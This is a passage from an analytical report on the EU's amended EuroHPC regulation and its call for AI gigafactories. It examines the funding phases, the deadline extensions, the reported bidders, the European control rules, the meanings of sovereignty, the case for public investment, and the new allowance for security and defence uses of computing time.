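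The last of these could cause disputes. Suppose a consortium wins with a plan to train large European models and later uses 90% of the site to run chatbots. The consortium could argue that its purpose has not changed, because the legal definition of a gigafactory covers inference as well as development. A well-drafted hosting agreement would state how much capacity must remain available for training.

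States' votes on the Governing Board are weighted by financial contribution only in decisions about a site's public governance body. These decisions have the same 75% threshold as those on supercomputer tenders. The Board selects the consortia under the population rule.

EuroHPC also said before the call that member states would have no role in evaluating or selecting bids. It wanted to avoid the impression that a government was choosing which company to subsidise, which could trigger the EU's State aid rules. For the same reason, a government must commit money without knowing who will win, and it may not limit its offer to single-country projects. But the states sit on the Board that approves the selection, which is consistent with EuroHPC's statement only if the Board largely follows the independent experts' ranking.

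### Recovery money and the national seal

Some governments had unspent money from the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's pandemic recovery fund, and had to use it by 31 August 2026. The amendment let them meet that deadline by irrevocably transferring the money to EuroHPC. If EuroHPC then rejected the gigafactory a government wanted to support, the money could still go to that project without a Union contribution, or to another AI or quantum investment in the country's recovery plan. Governments needed this arrangement because the call opened only a month before the recovery deadline and EuroHPC would not choose winners until 2027.

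States may also use recovery, regional or other programme funds for national machines in which the Union has no share. On request, EuroHPC gives such a machine an "AI and Compute Infrastructure Seal" and connects it to the European network. The state may offer EuroHPC some of the machine's time, but this does not count towards the state's matching contribution.

To earn the seal, a machine must perform at least as well as "any of the established EuroHPC supercomputers". That could mean matching only the weakest of them or matching all of them. The first reading is more plausible, since the second would require every national machine to match JUPITER.

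### A five-year contract with a body that ends in 2033

A guaranteed purchase must last at least five years, and under the call, the payment period starts when the site opens. EuroHPC ceases to exist on 31 December 2033. A gigafactory that opens on 1 January 2029 would complete the five-year minimum that day.

Consortia have up to 18 months between signing and opening. One that signs on 1 October 2027 and takes the full 18 months opens its gigafactory on 1 April 2029, and its last three months of payments fall after EuroHPC has closed. The second phase makes such an overrun almost certain, because the law extends the term after a substantial upgrade, and growth from 40,000 to 100,000 processors surely counts as one.

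The law makes the transfer or extension of ownership subject to EuroHPC's winding-up, but it does not specify who would take over a purchase contract. The tender makes second-phase funding conditional on several things, including a successor to EuroHPC. A late first-phase site would need a successor too, or a clause that transfers the contract to another EU body.

### The call: one billion firm, four billion hoped for

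The call provides for up to seven gigafactories in two lots. Each lot has a first phase with committed funding and a second phase that depends on future budgets.

| | Lot 1: medium | Lot 2: large |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum processors, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Union money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Minimum processors, second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
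| Further Union money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Minimum power for computing, second phase | 120 MW | 150 MW |

The Union has committed €1 billion in total, and the states must at least match it. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034. The headline figure of €30 billion combines up to €10 billion of public money with €20 billion expected from private investors (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, 2026). Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, contrasts that total with the roughly €1 billion the EU has committed.

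Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) attributes the phases to a lack of money and describes the plan as a retreat from the original €20 billion fund. But the number of sites rose from four or five to seven, which leaves less committed funding for each.

Under the fixed amounts, a medium site with €4 billion of equipment, as in the earlier example, would receive at most €500 million from the Union, or 12.5%, while a large one could still receive €680 million. Four medium and three large sites with that much equipment each would therefore cost the Union up to €4.04 billion instead of €4.76 billion.

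In the first phase, a medium gigafactory only has to be about as large as JUPITER. All seven sites together would have at least 220,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 600,000 after the second phase. Bidders must submit a binding plan for the expansion, but EuroHPC had earlier said that consortia must complete the "approved and funded" phases. If the next EU budget provides no money for the expansion, the Union may buy computing time from gigafactories that never reach the size given in the recital.

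### Moving deadlines

EuroHPC originally set the deadline for bids at 12 November 2026. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported an extension to 3 December after no bids had come in. The lack of bids three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since bidders for large contracts tend to submit late.

EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) confirms the December date for large sites but not the reported reason. On 5 November, EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures and submit financial commitments. It also told bidders in both lots to resubmit any drafts or tenders through new links, for technical reasons. At the end of November, El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía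 la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported another extension, to 30 December, with awards early in 2027. That extension presumably applies to large sites, and awards early in 2027 look optimistic for medium sites, given their February deadline.

The European AI Forum had warned in March 2026 that the timetable clashed with national budgets (EAIF, 2026). EuroHPC had planned to accept provisional commitments from member states without an adopted budget if they confirmed them six weeks before bids closed. But Article 12b(4) requires a member state to commit its money before the call opens, so a losing bidder might question whether a provisional commitment satisfies the law.

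### Who is bidding

EuroHPC has not named any bidders, so the best available sources are company statements and press reports. Stan (2026) reports that five firms have teamed up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic gigafactory: the network-equipment maker Nokia, the telecoms group Telia, the AI cloud companies Verda and Nscale, and the energy-storage maker Skeleton. According to Lockwood's notes from June 2026, a Nokia-led project for Finland, Estonia and Latvia would be next to the LUMI supercomputer in Kajaani. He also listed a Romanian consortium, Black Sea AI Gigafactory, without a clear industrial leader. In Germany, the cloud provider Polarise (2026) announced in August that it planned to bid as part of a consortium.

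Spain's group includes the state technology investor SETT, Telefónica, the builder ACS, the bank Santander, the AI company Multiverse Computing and the Catalan government. In September, Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) described the bid as far from ready to meet the EU's deadlines. By 19 November, Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) had reported that Brussels was demanding more powerful chips, which pushed bidders towards Nvidia's most expensive models and made it harder for Spain to compete with Germany, Italy and Greece. Two weeks earlier, EuroHPC had assured bidders that the content of the call documents had not changed.

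## Sovereignty: what the law secures and what it leaves to others

A gigafactory in Finland could be owned by Europeans and serve European users, yet still rely on an American company, Nvidia, for its most important part, the chips. Whether such a site makes the Union more independent depends on what independence means, and EU policy papers tend to define it loosely. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) quotes a definition from the Commission's Joint Research Centre that fits almost any computing project in Europe: "strategic independence in the digital domain while remaining open and connected".

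### EuroHPC's place in the EU's computing plans

The strategy behind the gigafactories is the AI Continent Action Plan, which the Commission launched on 9 April 2025. It covers computing, data, skills, the development and use of AI, and simpler regulation. The plan is a policy paper without legal force, so its parts need their own laws and funding. EuroHPC's part has advanced furthest, with an amended law and an open call for bids.

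A separate proposal, the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), covers ordinary data centres and cloud services. Published on 3 June, it is meant to triple the Union's data centre capacity in five to seven years. It would also rate the sovereignty of cloud services and require member states to decide which rating each public task needs. Grosswald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* describes four levels. The lowest requires data to stay on infrastructure in the EU. The highest, which covers defence, would in effect be open only to suppliers with EU-made and EU-controlled hardware and software.

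The act is still a proposal. EuroHPC's law needed only a non-binding opinion from the Parliament, but the Parliament decides on this act on an equal footing with the Council. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in November that some members of the Parliament want the act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help European industry grow. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that other interested parties, mostly from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory.

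EuroHPC's own future is less settled. In July 2025, the Commission proposed €175.3 billion for Horizon Europe in the 2028–2034 budget, up from €93.5 billion, and tied the programme to a new European Competitiveness Fund (Kroet, 2025). CSC (2025), the Finnish computing centre that hosts LUMI, said the proposal left questions about EuroHPC open and asked the Commission for more concrete plans.

Most joint undertakings share one founding law, but EuroHPC has its own. The Commission now wants a "Single Basic Act" for all of them. It opened a call for evidence in June 2026 (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission opens call for evidence on European Partnerships*, 2026). A consultation followed in July, and its results will feed into an impact assessment (ERA Portal Austria, 2026). The new rules should apply from 1 January 2028, the day after EuroHPC's normal deadline for launching calls, which leaves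 little time for delay.

In *Strengthening EuroHPC for Digital Leadership* (2026), CSC calls for a broader EuroHPC with steady funding. It wants EuroHPC to build up its centres' data services, combine quantum computers with supercomputers, and let AI factories help European firms design and test chips. As a host, CSC would benefit from much of this.

### Four meanings of sovereignty

The Regulation secures some kinds of independence much more firmly than others.

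| Meaning | EuroHPC supercomputers, including AI factories' | AI gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
| Machines on EU soil | Required | Required |
| European ownership or control | EuroHPC owns or co-owns the machine | Europeans must control the coordinator, but not every member |
| European components | An aim, "as far as possible" | The same aim, with no minimum share |
| Access for European users | Rules cover the whole machine | Guaranteed only for the hours that public funders buy |

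Location is the simplest to enforce. A machine in a member state is under the authority of European courts and inspectors, and a foreign government cannot easily remove it. But location gives limited protection if the operator is subject to foreign law. An American company's data centre in Frankfurt is on EU soil, yet the European Commission warns that large foreign cloud providers remain subject to laws at home that can force them to hand over data held abroad.

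For gigafactories, the law's control test applies mainly to the coordinator. Under Article 2(3e), people or firms established in the Union must control the coordinator "directly or indirectly, through ownership interest or via other means". This definition of control comes from the EU's anti-money-laundering rules, so a European majority shareholding may not be enough if a foreign investor can dictate decisions by contract.

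Suppose the coordinator is a Dublin company owned by another Irish company, which belongs to a group in California. The coordinator should fail the test even though its immediate owner is established in the Union, because the test includes indirect control. A company owned by an American founder who lives in Lisbon might pass, since the test seems to depend on where the owners are established rather than on their nationality.

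Other members of the consortium face a looser test. Article 12b(3) restricts or excludes firms from outside the Participating States if their participation would harm the Union's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security. A Norwegian firm can join freely because Norway is a Participating State, though it cannot be the coordinator. An American firm has at least three possible routes:

- It could join through a German subsidiary, because the paragraph refers to where a member is established. EuroHPC could narrow this route, since the Digital Europe rules allow security conditions for EU firms under foreign control.
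- The call may admit firms from other third countries if they meet security requirements.
- If the United States signed a cooperation agreement with EuroHPC, the restrictions would "in principle" no longer apply to American firms.

The last route became wider during the negotiations. In the Council of the European Union's draft *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (September 2025), cooperation agreements covered only access to the Union's computing time. In the final law, they also cover consortium membership.

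The law does not limit the combined share that foreign-controlled members may own. If the coordinator is a separate company, it could hold 30% of a gigafactory while an American investor holds 70%. The experts would probably mark such a bid down because contribution to strategic autonomy is a selection criterion, but Article 12b does not automatically exclude it.

The rules on components are even weaker. Article 3 of the 2021 regulation called for a supply chain that limited the risk of disruption but did not require it to be European, and neither did the September 2025 draft. The final text of the Council of the European Union says "as far as possible on a European supply chain", but it also calls for "the best components, technologies and knowledge". When the best chips are American, the call for the best components largely cancels the preference for European ones.

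For example, if a European chip were half as fast as an Nvidia H100, a large gigafactory would need 200,000 of them to meet the second-phase minimum of 100,000 H100-equivalents. If each chip used as much power as an H100, the electricity bill would roughly double. The consortium could reject the European chip without breaching Article 3, which in any case describes EuroHPC's mission and does not set a purchasing rule for consortia. A consortium without a technology supplier must ensure "Union added value" in its tender and consider supply-chain security, but neither condition requires European processors.

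EuroHPC has stronger powers over the machines it buys itself. The regulation, adopted by the Council of the European Union in 2021, allows but does not require it to act as first customer for technology mainly developed in the Union and to exclude suppliers for reasons of security or strategic autonomy. JUPITER shows the usual compromise, with European contractors and Nvidia processors. The Council was bolder about quantum computing, where it wants a supply chain "based on technologies made and designed in Europe".

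European users have assured access only to the public share of a gigafactory, which came to 5.7% of the hours in the earlier example of a large site. The consortium can sell the rest worldwide. Open Future points out that the tender allows hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to be anchor customers. The services these companies provide to their own users may fall outside the site's sovereignty conditions.

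The Regulation is stricter than that suggests, and the tender cannot override it. Under Article 12b(17), the hosting agreement must apply the restrictions on third-country members to non-Union users as well. The public governance body can also veto sensitive access deals with third-country entities. These rules apply to the hyperscaler itself, but it is unclear whether they cover the customers to whom it resells computing time.

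EuroHPC must give direct access to its supercomputers in emergencies, but Article 12b contains no similar power over a gigafactory's private computing hours. The hosting agreement could create one, because it must provide for "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" by the Union. Without such a power, the Union might have to compete with other customers for extra time during a crisis.

### The case for public money

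The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025) justifies co-investment as a way to develop and use the next generation of AI in Europe. This justification assumes that Europe lacks the computing power for frontier models, that the market will not supply it, that a minority share of public money will attract the rest of the investment, and that the result will be European AI.

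#### Europe lacks the computing power

The largest AI factories are to have about 25,000 processors, far fewer than the largest American clusters. The American company xAI started a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis in 2024 and had about 200,000 processors there by early 2025. In October 2025, Amazon announced that a cluster it had built for Anthropic contained nearly 500,000 of Amazon's own chips, each slower than an H100. Chinese companies publish less about their clusters, so comparisons with China are less certain. *EU offers 10 billion euros for seven AI gigafactories* (2026) cites a 2025 American assessment that put Europe well behind the United States and China.

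Even a full-sized gigafactory would not put Europe ahead. At the useful speed per processor assumed earlier, 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 290 days to perform 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a hundred times the AI Act's threshold for presumed systemic risk. The 40,000 processors in a large site's first phase would take about two years.

The best objection is that European developers could do more with the machines they have. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000 Nvidia chips, while JUPITER has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s. But JUPITER divides its time among many projects, and a developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving users. The objection is partly right, though, because chips are not the only shortage. CSC, which runs supercomputers, stresses that Europe also needs better data and more skilled people.

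#### The market will not supply it

The European Commission reports that European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Three foreign companies control over 70% of the market. Europe therefore depends on foreign providers, but investors are still building data centres there, largely for American tenants. Open Future, drawing on the Commission's impact assessment for the cloud act, explains that data centre operators often lease new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts pay back the investment faster.

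European developers may not want that much computing power yet. Under the recitals of the 2021 Regulation, EuroHPC should target "proven market failures" and not crowd out private investment. The European Commission proposed the gigafactory amendment without an impact assessment, so it did not test whether the proposal met that standard. It consulted governments and companies and invited expressions of interest, but the replies mainly show that companies are interested in building gigafactories with public support.

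A defender could reply that a start-up cannot sign a ten-year lease, so lenders do not see its demand until someone builds the capacity. This is plausible, and the bids will give some evidence, because the tender asks for letters of intent and advance contracts from customers. The evidence would be stronger if many of those customers were European AI developers rather than hyperscalers or public bodies.

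Electricity is a separate obstacle that buying computing time does little to remove. At the second-phase minimum, seven gigafactories would need 930 megawatts for computing alone. A 150-megawatt site running constantly would use about 1.3 terawatt-hours a year, so every €10 difference in the price of a megawatt-hour would change the consortium's annual electricity bill by about €13 million.

The Cloud and AI Development Act would steer data centres towards places with spare grid capacity and simplify the rules for building them. But consortia must open their gigafactories within 18 months of signing, so the first ones will need sites where power is already available or soon will be. A good grid connection may therefore help a bidder more than a better plan for training models.

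#### Public money will attract private money

The Commission hopes that up to €10 billion in guaranteed purchases will attract €20 billion from private investors. The tender, as Open Future quotes it, calls the public buyers a "strategic anchor customer" that provides "exceptional revenue predictability".

If public buyers take only 5.7% of a site's possible hours in the first phase, lenders will care much more about who buys the other 94%. Open Future argues that the customers large enough to buy those hours will probably include the companies whose dominance Europe wants to reduce. Public money would then help finance infrastructure for those companies.

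The tender does require bidders that depend on a few large customers to present a time-bound plan to broaden their customer base. A European-controlled site with an American main tenant also gives Europe a building, a grid connection and the right to choose the next tenant. But if a hyperscaler rents 60% of the processors for five years, European developers will get access to those processors only when they are old. A good hosting agreement would therefore set dates and minimum shares for European customers.

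Investors may be concerned about bureaucracy as well as money. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports that Portugal's bid involves up to €200 million of public money for computing time, which EuroHPC would match. The head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce told a Portuguese newspaper that German investors were watching the project but worried about bureaucracy.

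#### The result will be European AI

A gigafactory's private customers do not have to train European models, and the free public hours for open European models are optional. Open Future also questions the choice of such large sites, because building them steers European AI towards methods that need them. If most European firms adapt existing models to their own data, AI factories and ordinary cloud services may suit them better than gigafactories. The counterargument is that firms plan around the computing power they can get, so today's modest demand may be weak evidence of what they would do with more.

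Dependence on American chips is harder to address. Stan notes that the chips in the gigafactories will still come from the United States. In January 2025 the US government published a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to several EU countries, including Poland and Portugal. The next administration withdrew it in May, before the caps took effect, but the episode showed that the United States could restrict supplies even to allies.

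Owning chips still gives more protection than renting them from a foreign cloud. A foreign provider can close an account at once, whereas installed processors keep working if exports stop. Their owners would gradually lose access to spare parts, software updates and newer chips, so the protection would last perhaps a few years. Europe also has some leverage because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

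In the longer term, the Commission hopes to develop European processors. On 3 June 2026 it proposed a second Chips Act, which AENEAS's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) describes as building on a first act that helped mobilise more than €52 billion. Mondaq's *EU proposes tech sovereignty package with major implications for digital markets* reports a target of €120 billion in investment by 2035 and "Grand Challenges" for AI chips. The first gigafactories will probably have to order their processors long before a competitive European one is available. EuroHPC could help by buying European prototypes for smaller machines, where a chip that performs poorly would do less damage.

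### Military and security use

The 2021 version of Article 16(1) said that the use of EuroHPC supercomputers "shall focus on civilian applications". The 2026 amendment deleted those words. It also added "security-use needs" to the needs that EuroHPC's systems should address under Article 3, and required the Governing Board to set rules for security projects that use the Union's computing hours at AI gigafactories.

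The change is smaller than it first looks, because the old text focused on civilian work but left room for some other work. The recitals of the Council of the European Union expressly included cybersecurity applications with both civilian and military uses. Article 17(9), which remains, already required EuroHPC to give direct access at the Union's request in cases that the Union considers essential for its "security and defence".

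The ordinary route to computing time has changed. Suppose a Ukrainian start-up wants to train navigation software for military drones. It can apply for the Union's computing hours because Ukraine is associated with Horizon Europe, and small firms can get free time for their own innovation. Before 2026, EuroHPC could have rejected the project because it was not civilian. Now it would need another reason, such as a breach of the condition that work on AI-optimised machines be "trustworthy and ethical". The AI Act would offer little guidance, since it exempts systems made exclusively for military purposes.

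National defence ministries have also gained a clearer route to computing time. A ministry simulating a missile's flight could describe the work as a public-sector application, which Article 16(1) still favours, and use its own country's hours. A large arms manufacturer working on its next commercial product would have to pay for the Union's computing time, within the 20% limit on commercial use.

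Horizon Europe's current rules still require the research it funds to focus exclusively on civil applications. The Commission has proposed allowing support for dual-use projects in the programme from 2028. If that passes, a drone project could receive both a research grant and the computing time to carry it out.

In its explanatory memorandum, the European Commission explained the change only by saying that the amendment would allow "civilian and security applications". Its draft recitals listed defence among the sectors that need large amounts of computing power, and the Council of the European Union kept the word in September 2025. The final law has no such list, and none of its recitals explains why the civilian focus disappeared.

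This leaves some doubt about weapons research. Article 17(9) mentions security and defence separately, so one could argue that "security-use needs" covers border protection or cybersecurity but not weapons. The more natural reading is that weapons research is now possible, because Article 16(1) no longer contains wording that excludes it. The Governing Board could still exclude it in its access rules. For the Union's gigafactory hours, the Board would decide under the population rule, so neutral countries such as Austria and Ireland could not block military use on their own.

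The law can allow defence work on machines that are unsuitable for it. If the highest level of the proposed cloud rating applied to EuroHPC, and Grosswald's reading of it is right, a machine with American processors would not qualify. Defence ministries could then legally use computers that, by the Commission's own standard, are too dependent on foreign technology for their most sensitive work.
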